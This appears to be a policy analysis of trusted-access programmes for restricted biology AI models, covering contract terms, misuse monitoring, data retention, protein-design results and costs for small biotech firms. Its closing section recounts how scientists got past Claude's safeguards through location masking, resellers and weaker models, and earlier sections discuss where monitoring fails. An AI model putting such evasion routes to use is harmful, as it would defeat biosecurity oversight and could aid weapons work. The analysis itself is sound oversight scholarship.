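Under clause 5, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or set new conditions. The addendum gives the customer no notice period, no deadline for OpenAI's decision and no right of appeal. OpenAI has a good reason to suspend an account immediately if someone may have stolen the password, but a permanent termination without an explanation is harder to justify, since by then the immediate danger has passed.

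A company that pays by the token may lose little in fees if its access is withdrawn, but an interruption mid-project could cost much more. A small company should keep its prompts, results and analysis code in its own systems and know which parts of its work it could continue with another model.

Clause 6 is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a third party has a claim against OpenAI because someone used the customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms, the customer pays the damages and reasonable legal fees. The clause covers "any use" of the credentials, so it could include use by someone who stole them. It also overrides conflicting terms in the ordinary agreement, so a limit on liability there may not protect the customer. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a promise are exempt.

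The indemnity gives companies a strong reason to protect their accounts. But the damage from a biological attack would exceed a start-up's assets many times over, so the start-up would go bankrupt and OpenAI would recover very little. Before signing, a small company should ask a lawyer what the indemnity covers and ask its insurer whether its policy covers liabilities it takes on by contract.

Clause 7 lets OpenAI change the terms by posting a new version on the application page. The change takes effect on posting unless OpenAI states otherwise, is not retroactive, and binds any customer who continues to use the programme. Under its ordinary services agreement, OpenAI emails customers when an update materially reduces what a service can do. An approved company could therefore get an email about the loss of a feature but miss a new security duty, so it needs someone to check the page regularly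 and save dated copies.

The addendum's most sensible requirement is that customers monitor their own staff, since they can do that better than OpenAI can. Placing the financial risk on customers is less fair, because a start-up is much less able than OpenAI to bear a large loss.

### What a pattern shows that a single request does not

Offline monitoring happens after the model has answered, so the developer can use slower and more thorough methods than a real-time filter allows. In 2025, for example, Anthropic looked for jailbreaks offline with more powerful classifiers than it used in real time. Offline, the developer can also examine many requests together, including requests from different sessions and accounts.

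Some misuse is visible only across a series of requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping the model will answer one. Each variation might look like an ordinary question even though the whole series is very unusual. In biology, a harmless-looking request can also be one step in a dangerous project, as Tom's Guide noted in its report on the accounts Anthropic blocked in 2026.

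Weak evidence can add up. Suppose that one approved account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as a legitimate scientist to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are still only about 1 in 50,000. If the account makes ten such requests and each is independent evidence, the odds increase by a factor of 1,024, to about 1 in 100, which is high enough for a person to review the account.

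Real requests are not independent, however. A scientist who asks one question about growing a virus will probably ask nine more for the same project, so ten related questions may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Comparing requests with the approved use helps with this problem if the application was specific. Ten questions about low virus yields are normal for a company approved to make viral vectors, but a company approved to analyse cancer genomes would need to explain them.

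Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, but a weapons project could take many months. If it took six, the stored records would cover about a sixth of the work at any one time. Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer, so an early flag could still help a later reviewer, but requests that looked innocent at the time would have been deleted.

### From a flag to the loss of access

OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, though it treats customer vetting as the main safeguard. It trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions rather than refuse them, but the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's more widely available models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time.

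This means approved scientists face fewer interruptions from a classifier that wrongly flags ordinary virology as dangerous. The drawback is that once the model has answered a dangerous question it should have refused, monitoring can only prevent further help.

OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access, and use that is materially inconsistent with the approved purpose. It combines automated classifiers with information about the account or organisation and what the customer has told it. It also watches for changes in how a customer accesses the model and who uses it. If a company approved for five scientists suddenly had 50 users, OpenAI would have a reason to ask why, even if all their prompts were harmless.

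Suppose the gene therapy start-up from the previous section begins asking about lentiviral vectors without updating its application, which mentions only adeno-associated virus. A classifier might flag the questions, and a reviewer would see the mismatch. OpenAI could then ask the company to explain. The company might simply have started a new therapy project. If the founders did not know about the questions, they would have to find out whether an employee or someone outside the company had sent them.

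The quality of the review depends on who does it. OpenAI promises specialist review of potentially high-risk activity only "where available", and the process varies with how the customer uses the model and how much information OpenAI has. A virologist could probably tell within minutes that the lentiviral questions fit a gene therapy project, but a reviewer without that background might see only a company asking about a virus derived from HIV.

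OpenAI can monitor a customer's account more closely, request information, restrict what the customer may do, or require it to fix a security problem. It can also revoke access altogether, even if nobody has misused the model. OpenAI tries to detect customers that fail to maintain the required access controls, so a start-up that forgets to close a former employee's account could face any of these measures without having a dangerous request on record.

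This range of responses is more reassuring than clause 5 of the Trusted Access addendum, but OpenAI does not commit to trying the milder ones first. It also sets no deadline for a review, so a company whose access is suspended cannot tell whether to wait or look for another model.

### Why biotech companies do not want records kept

Before a biotech company has a product to sell, its main asset is usually unpublished research, such as the sequence of an engineered viral shell or the identity of the protein a new drug is meant to act on. A competitor that learned the drug's target could start working on it immediately, and a leak before the company files for a patent could prevent it from getting one.

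A scientist reveals much of this by using a model properly, because a useful question about a failed experiment includes the virus, the cells, the procedure and the result. Software that sends requests through the API may include whole sequences in them. If the developer keeps everything for 30 days, its records always contain the last month of research details that the company has sent.

Zero data retention avoids this, but it also limits monitoring. The developer can still automatically check each request as it arrives, but cannot later compare it with other requests.

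Anthropic judged that risk too great for its strongest models. Its 30-day storage rule, introduced with Fable 5, covers all Mythos-class models, so it applies to vetted biologists too. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the rule with OpenAI's decision to seek a technical way to keep offering zero retention.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read a customer's stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

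A company can also limit the data it exposes. Anthropic lets customers turn on retention only in the workspaces where they use the covered models and keep zero retention in the others. A start-up could use Mythos for general virology questions and an older model for its most secret sequences, but it would then be using the weaker model for what may be its most valuable work.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Hackers could still steal that data, and sharing it with a possible competitor is still uncomfortable. Reuters reported that Anthropic wants to find treatments for rare diseases, which many gene therapy companies also work on. A strict review procedure helps, but a founder would still have to trust Anthropic to keep its safety reviewers separate from its drug researchers.

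"Zero" retention also has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows storage where Anthropic needs it to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for zero retention, which does not cover every feature. Under its current data rules, OpenAI keeps files uploaded for storage, and jobs that fine-tune a model on a customer's data, until someone deletes them. If a company connects the model to an outside database, the database owner's rules apply to whatever the model sends there. A biotech company should check these details before it uploads a large file of sequencing data.

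OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an honest company with one employee under suspicion but, if the whole company is under suspicion, warns the people OpenAI wants to investigate.

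### Letting the customer keep the records

OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that look for patterns while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, and Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a company can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and flag signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no one at Anthropic has to read the content.

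Customers can store the data themselves, manage the encryption keys and have Anthropic's part of the review fully automated, but they must request each option separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Anthropic's application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

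Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This is surprising because Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires stored data, but Fable's strict biology filter limits the biological risk. Anthropic's announcement does not extend the concession to Mythos, so it may not cover the biologists with the fewest restrictions.

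OpenAI's system is similar, but it gives OpenAI more information and more power. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems examine related requests together and, when they find a risk, send OpenAI the category and severity of the alert but not the content. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

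*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, how long it keeps the data, and what it does with the data. The table covers similar questions for the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can read flagged content | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small group of approved reviewers | Anthropic |
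| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options chosen | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | The customer |
| OpenAI's default API logs | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's staff, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it | OpenAI, using the category and severity, and the customer |

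### The customer as its own supervisor

The obvious objection to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is that the customer supervises itself. How serious this is depends on who is misusing the model.

If someone steals an employee's password, the customer wants to stop the misuse as much as Anthropic does. It can also ask the employee whether she sent the requests, which Anthropic could not easily do. The customer is also well placed to judge whether a single employee has gone beyond an assigned project. In both cases, letting the customer review flagged requests may be safer than sending them to an outside reviewer, as long as they don't go to the person under suspicion.

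That condition is hard to meet in a small company. The head of operations may not understand a flag about virology, and the scientist who does may be the person who sent the flagged request. A start-up could arrange for a board member or an outside biosafety adviser to review flags about senior scientists, but it would have to arrange this before the first flag arrived.

Self-review fails when the people running the company are the danger. They would learn that Anthropic's systems had flagged them and could decide that no action was necessary. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any alert to Anthropic when a customer ignores a serious flag. The real-time filters would still apply, since the new system does not change how the model behaves, but those filters are looser for vetted biologists.

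The system's origins help explain this weakness. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how the banks' security chiefs worked on questions such as who holds the data and when a person may look at it. A large bank has a security department and undergoes government examinations. A new biotech company may have no security department or government examiners, so its founder might receive flags that would go to a professional investigator at a bank.

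The customer's control over storage could also weaken the analysis. The Stack reported that companies can keep the data under their own retention policies. If a company could delete everything after a day, Anthropic's systems would have almost no history to compare. Anthropic would need to set a minimum retention period for the monitoring to work as intended, and its announcement does not give one.

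OpenAI's design works better against dishonest customers because OpenAI gets a signal they cannot suppress. But it is riskier for honest customers, because an alert marked as biological and severe could come from a weapons project or from a vaccine company's normal work, and OpenAI could restrict the account without knowing which. To appeal, the company might have to show OpenAI the unpublished research it had used the system to protect.

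Customers also have to trust that the privacy protections work as OpenAI describes them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published the technical details. OpenAI's data rules now refer to a technical white paper. Security experts can review a written design, but only an audit of the running system could confirm that OpenAI follows it.

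For customers with loosened biology restrictions, it would be better to send serious flags to an outside biologist as well as to the customer. The biologist would be bound to secrecy, work for neither the developer nor a competitor, and tell the developer only whether the activity fits the approved use. This would prevent a dishonest company from dismissing a warning by itself. An honest company would have to share a small part of its research with one more person, but it would not have to choose between showing its secrets to OpenAI and losing its access.

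## What biotech companies gain and lose

How much a restricted model improves a company's research determines whether the checks, contract terms and monitoring are worth accepting. The best evidence comes from protein design, because a laboratory can test within weeks whether a designed protein works. Learning whether these models lead to more approved medicines will take much longer.

### Protein designs tested in the laboratory

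Nearly half of the binders that Mythos 5.1 designed worked, but Anthropic's launch announcement covers that test in a single paragraph. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an earlier test much more fully. That test used two models: Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale. The model had to deliver 30 binders for each target. It chose where on the target to attach them, ran publicly available protein design software, improved the candidates on the computer and ranked them. Anthropic's staff wrote a long set of instructions at the start, then only approved access requests and kept the computers running.

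Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) did, and the models produced at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets.

| Model and set-up | Length of session | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 48 hours | 26.7% |
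| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, repeated | 35.1% |

Because an outside party measured the results, they are much stronger evidence than a company's own score on a written test. The comparison with human work is weaker. Anthropic calculated the typical rate of 10 to 15% from a public database of protein designs, so no specialists worked on the same targets with the same computing power. The closest to a direct comparison is an earlier Adaptyv Bio competition for a protein called RBX1. Mythos Preview had a 40% hit rate on RBX1, compared with 3.7% for the competition's entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But the entrants may have had far less computing power.

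Anthropic also reported that on three targets, Mythos 5.1's binders attached ten times more strongly than the best competition designs. For one of these targets, a protein from the Nipah virus, Anthropic compared them only with competition designs aimed at the same part of the protein. A competition design aimed at a different part matched Claude's best binder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a different approach. GPT-6.2 worked out the shape of each binder through reasoning and ordinary code, without specialist software. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 designs bound (10.9%), with successes on all five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported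 19%. GPT-6 models did better when they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (very small antibodies) that already worked, and 128 of 182 new versions bound (70%).

The two companies' hit rates come from different targets and methods, so they can't be used to judge whose model is better. They are some evidence that much of Claude's success came from operating specialist tools well. A large drug company already employs people who can do that, so a start-up without a computational biologist would gain much more, provided it can pay for the computing. Anthropic allowed up to 2,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each target in the one-at-a-time sessions. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to up to $6,250 per target, not counting the model's fees and the laboratory tests.

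Anthropic points out that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and that finding a strong one is only the first step toward a medicine. According to figures from OpenAI that Axios reported in April 2026, a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years from target discovery to approval, and only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. At that time, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed the final phase of trials. If designing a binder takes three months of a 12-year project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only 2%. A company would probably gain more by trying many more targets for the same money.

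### What customers and developers report

Accounts from named customers contain much less evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which announced an update to its life-science model, quotes Mishal Patel of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, who welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery. Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery* reported that Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were already applying it to their research. These statements show that serious organisations consider the model worth trying, but they include no figures for time saved or experiments avoided. Companies also rarely criticise a new partner in its own announcement.

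In OpenAI's own tests, that version of GPT-Rosalind scored modestly higher than GPT-5.5, the general model it is built on. It scored 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, where it also used 31% fewer tokens. The gap was larger in a test on real laboratory procedures, at 63.2% against 55.8%. A company approved for OpenAI's general models but not for GPT-Rosalind may therefore lose little, especially if it uses a general model newer than GPT-5.5.

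Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind* relays a more impressive result. When only the best of ten attempts counted, the model beat more than 95% of human experts at a prediction task and about 84% of them at generating sequences. A scientist who has to pick one of the ten without knowing the answer would do worse on average.

Anthropic's boldest claim is that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design ten times faster. The Decoder attributed this figure to Anthropic's own protein designers, who know the field well but are employed by the company selling the model. A drug company could test the figure by splitting similar projects evenly between teams with the model and teams without it.

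### What a company can do without approval

Companies that fail or skip the checks keep much of this benefit. Opus 4.8 needed no special approval, and its hit rate was only four percentage points below Mythos Preview's in the same set-up. With a few hundred designs per model, that gap could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also designed binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several expert groups had struggled with. Mythos Preview failed to do so, and Anthropic could not explain the difference.

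General models can also do routine chemistry. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one compound that a contract laboratory had already checked. The model analysed the compound's structure in 23 minutes and its purity in 19, and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but its staff spent only about two minutes processing each structural spectrum by hand, so a company would mostly save waiting time. A chemist still needs to check the results, because in a follow-up analysis the model first reported that four signals had disappeared when only two had, and then corrected itself.

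HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, runs on existing models such as Opus 4.8 and requires no special access. A company that mostly analyses data, writes code or designs binders for human proteins could reasonably start with Claude Science and apply for a restricted model only if Opus refuses too many of its requests.

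A gene therapy company is worse off because its work involves viruses, which makes it more likely to run into the safeguards on Opus as well. A test of binders against mostly human proteins is weak evidence of what such a company would lose. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5's blocked abilities could give "genuine assistance to a researcher developing a new medical treatment". The companies that would gain most from approval are therefore often those whose applications need the closest review.

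### Who waits and who goes without

Anthropic's access programme for life scientists was invite-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. A company without an invitation could therefore have waited up to five months to apply, from the launch of Fable 5 in June to Anthropic's call for applications in November.

Five months is about 3 to 4% of a drug's usual development time. For a start-up with 18 months of funding, it is more than a quarter of the time available to produce results that will persuade investors. A large company can work on other projects in the meantime, but a start-up may have only one.

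The review adds to the wait. OpenAI lets institutions track their GPT-Rosalind applications online, but its guide gives no typical or maximum review time. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the notice, and warns that reapplying does not guarantee approval. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's page on Mythos includes the number of rejected applicants. The remaining evidence comes from complaints such as those on OpenAI's user forum, where the virologist in Taiwan described being blocked without an affordable way to apply. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because satisfied customers have little reason to post.

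Small companies also have more trouble with the governance requirements. Anthropic cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 72% of healthcare and life-science companies planned to use AI agents within two years, but only 28% felt ready to handle the risk and governance involved. A start-up with no compliance staff is therefore unlikely to find this work easy.

The programmes are poorly suited to self-employed scientists. A freelance bioinformatician may work for several biotech companies, but a ChatGPT subscription does not include access to GPT-Rosalind, and one client's approval does not cover work for another. Anthropic's free seats are for research groups at academic and nonprofit institutions.

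Customers of cloud platforms face a different delay. A company whose lawyers and security staff have already approved Amazon must repeat the process with OpenAI to get GPT-Rosalind. This can be slow at a large company, where many departments have to agree, so small companies are not the only ones affected.

Organisations outside the United States have waited longest, because both developers admitted American customers first. A Danish or Indian company that does excellent research and passes every check on its staff may still have to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on admitting foreign organisations.

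### Running research on a model that can change

Researchers need to be able to repeat an analysis and get the same result, or at least know why it differs. Language models already make this difficult because they can answer the same question in different ways. A fallback makes it harder because the answer may come from another model.

Suppose a company uses Fable to rank 1,000 candidate proteins, and the filter sends 50 of them to Opus. If Opus tends to give slightly higher scores than Fable, some of the 50 will rise in the ranking for no biological reason. The company might then spend money making and testing the wrong proteins. The TNFα result shows that the company can't correct for this by assuming Opus is always slightly worse.

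Results can also change over time. Between June and September, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter and replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback. A company that selected Fable 5 and ran the same script in June and again in September could therefore have received answers from three models.

IntuitionLabs recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and repeat the analyses behind important decisions. This is sound advice, and a programmer can automate most of it. But repeating an analysis costs money, and a small company may not know in advance which results will matter. A cheaper precaution is to use Opus from the start for any step that often triggers the filter, so that one model handles the whole step.

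Customers can keep such records only if the developer tells them about every change. Anthropic notifies users when a biology question goes to another model, but it at first hid one of Fable 5's other restrictions, which affected people developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that after strong criticism, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less information, but in drug research it could spoil an experiment without anyone knowing.

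OpenAI lets Research customers keep using GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for existing work after the release of the GPT-6 version. This is useful because a company can finish a study with the model it started with. The guide contains no commitment on how long the older model will remain available, so a company planning a two-year study should ask.

A customer can also lose access to a model altogether, even if it is careful with passwords and paperwork. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch because of US export controls. DIGIT reported that the government later lifted those controls. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations.

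Temporary offers can also end mid-project. Anthropic's free seats last 12 months, and an earlier round of Claude Science grants, worth up to $30,000 each, covered work from September 1 to December 1, 2026. Three months is enough to analyse existing data, but a laboratory might still be waiting for its first test results when the credits run out.

A company can reduce its dependence on one developer by seeking approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It would then have two sets of terms to follow and two applications to keep up to date. A start-up that can't manage this could at least test its main tasks on a second model in advance, so it knows what it would lose if its access were suspended.

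### When the vendor also develops drugs

Anthropic decides which drug developers may use its strongest biology model, and it has begun to develop drugs itself. In October 2025, TipRanks contrasted Anthropic, which it reported wanted to help scientists, with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that develops its own drugs. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start drug programmes. BetaKit noted that Anthropic was also promoting its work for the drug makers Sanofi and Novo Nordisk at the time.

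*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by Geo News, describes Anthropic's laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and its purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million in stock. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, called the field one of the company's biggest investments by staff and resources. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board.

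Anthropic has several answers to the worry that it competes with its customers. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically". Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, quotes the company as denying that it is "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Anthropic plans early research, before human trials, on diseases that drug companies neglect because treatments would earn too little, and has promised to keep customers' data separate from its own research. According to 李, in *Anthropic悄悄建起生物实验室！Claude指挥机器人做实验，AI制药再进一步*, Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged that customers might still worry, and said this was partly why Anthropic stays out of clinical trials.

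These answers should reassure a large drug company more than a small one. A company that sells cancer drugs worldwide has little to fear from research on a neglected disease, but start-ups often choose rare diseases because larger companies don't work on them. Many start-ups also never run a large trial, and instead find a promising molecule and license it to a bigger company. Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may do the same with its own discoveries. If so, it could compete with these start-ups despite its decision to stay out of clinical trials.

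Separating the data addresses only part of the conflict of interest, because Anthropic could still delay a competitor by reviewing its application slowly. There is no evidence that it has done so, but an applicant that waits for months has no way to find out why.

Anthropic's own scientists also had a head start. When the company launched Mythos 5 in June, the model had already produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets, and Anthropic was studying them. Outside drug developers could not use Fable 5 for the same work. This block gave Anthropic several months with a research tool that most of its potential competitors could not buy, although safety was a genuine reason for the block and a developer has to test its model before selling it.

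Until Anthropic's new monitoring system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with zero data retention can keep that arrangement when using Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not extend this to life scientists, even though they have the most reason to worry about a seller with its own drug programme.

Outside review would help most with applications from companies that work on the same diseases as Anthropic. Anthropic could also publish how long its reviews take, with separate figures for companies in fields where it runs its own programmes.

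### Whether the controls favour large drug companies

Large drug companies came to these programmes with an advantage. *ChatGPT, Claude, or Gemini?* (2026), a newsletter article, counted 27 partnerships between major drug makers and OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by May 2026. A company with such a partnership has a contract, an account representative and a record of past use before it applies. Large drug companies can also manage better without approval. They have their own AI tools and decades of private research data, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*. GSK has decided to build its systems in-house.

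OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they offer smaller groups several kinds of help. Some offers make a model cheaper, while others give access to restricted biology capabilities.

| Offer | Who can apply | What it provides | Does it open restricted biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of academic and nonprofit research groups worldwide | Free or $15 seats for a year | No |
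| Anthropic's AI for Science credits | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 per project | No, biologists and chemists were limited to Opus when Anthropic announced the expansion |
| Anthropic's rare disease grants | Researchers and early-stage biotech companies | Credits for Opus or other general models approved for biology | No |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free GPT-Rosalind seats without the API | Yes |
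| OpenAI's managed workspace | Qualified organisations without an Enterprise account | A place to use GPT-Rosalind | Yes |

Anthropic's offers are generous, but money is rarely what stops a virologist from using Fable. The University of Rhode Island told its researchers that one scientist could add up to 25 laboratory members to the free plan, which would normally cost $20 per person a month, saving a full group about $6,000 a year. Neither this plan nor the rare disease grants described in Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) lifts the biology restrictions. The grants could pay for a start-up's data analysis but would not let the company use Mythos to redesign a viral shell.

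The programme's rules also let Anthropic select researchers for its AI for Science credits "in its sole discretion", and applicants agree to accept its decisions. That is normal for a grant, but grants awarded this way would be a poor substitute for fair access if Anthropic became one of the few suppliers of a tool that every drug developer needed.

OpenAI's offers address the objection better because they give customers access to the restricted model itself. The managed workspace is especially useful to small companies because they can use it without a large contract, though they still have to pass OpenAI's governance checks.

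The controls therefore favour large companies, mostly through delay and paperwork. The advantage is smaller in work that Opus or another general model can already do. Developers could narrow the gap without loosening any safety check by setting a deadline for first decisions, accepting a university or shared laboratory as a start-up's sponsor, and paying for an outside biosafety adviser for small companies that can't afford one. Anthropic already gives some researchers $50,000 in credits per project, which is more than a few days of an adviser's time would cost.

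## Misuse and accidents by qualified scientists

Identity checks are designed to catch impostors, so they do very little to stop a scientist who intends to cause harm but applies under her own name, from a real laboratory, with a project that fits her job. Such scientists are presumably very rare, but they are the best able to use the output of a less restricted model.

### The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed

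Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own service. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it thought identifying them could put them in danger.

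None of the five was an approved customer of an access programme. They worked in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they reached it by hiding their location or going through resellers. None used Fable or Mythos.

| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | Did the biology classifier stop it? | Who was behind the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application, and later the editing of research write-ups | It stopped the application but not the later editing | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute |
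| Avian influenza | Study design, data analysis and writing, over several weeks | Only on the stronger models | A researcher in a credible institution |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | A complete grant application, in about an hour | No | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory |
| Venom peptides | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Mostly not | A state-supported research programme |
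| Bacterial toxins and a viral protein | Computer redesign and quarterly progress reports | Mostly not | A national research programme |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The applicants wanted to alter it in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Scientists call this gain-of-function research, and it can contribute to better vaccines. The combination of the subject and a military institute's involvement worried Anthropic, so it investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. It found a platform that resold model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities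 and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and Claude then helped edit documents from the same project.

The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. They all went through Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this subject. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a better model could have given. The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

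Much of the scientists' work went through before Anthropic banned their accounts, although news coverage generally described them as having been blocked. Anthropic explains that the classifier let the toxin and venom research pass by design, because it was built to keep novices from obtaining known weapons and these scientists were working on new compounds. The company banned both accounts for breaking its rules on location, which apply whatever the user is working on.

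Anthropic also learned much of what made these cases worrying from context rather than from any single request. In the venom case, it found out about the state support from information the researcher had shared with Claude. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude that the progress reports should keep the identities of the toxin and the viral protein vague.

### What is known about their intentions

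Very little is known about the cases Anthropic reported. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told the New York Times that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, went well beyond Anthropic's claims when he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

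Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, telling Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from these cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. All the pathogens are public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also sponsors infectious disease research to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see a scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

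The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence than it first appears, because anyone in a blocked region has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are designing a weapon or a painkiller. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the scientists could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, since a regional block is no reason to obscure a toxin's name. But scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

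How dangerous the orthopoxvirus proposal appears depends on how it is described. Gounder summarised it as an attempt to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences. According to Anthropic, the applicant proposed to delete a gene that helps the virus evade those defences and to confirm that the virus became weaker in mice. Knowing which gene has this effect would help someone make the virus either safer or more dangerous.

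Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. So a minority of scientists at state institutes probably work on weapons, and an AI company has few ways of telling them apart from their colleagues.

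### Whether an access programme would have admitted them

A trusted access programme would probably have rejected all five applicants because of where they worked, so these cases are a poor test of whether its other checks can detect a dangerous project. Imagining the same five projects at institutes in France or Canada is a better test.

The orthopoxvirus laboratory would be a strong applicant for access because it has high-containment facilities and weakening a virus is a normal part of vaccine research. The venom project explicitly aimed to find new painkillers and antidepressants, which is drug development. The toxin project would also look therapeutic on an application form, though a reviewer who asked which toxins it involved might have received an evasive answer, which would have been a warning sign.

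Judging the other two projects would require a reviewer who understood the biology. The influenza researcher had a credible institution and a purpose that presumably matched its mission, so a reviewer would have to object to the experiments themselves. The same is true of the chikungunya project, because a developer that serves biodefence customers can hardly reject every military institute. So at least three of the five projects could plausibly have passed the checks on identity, affiliation and purpose.

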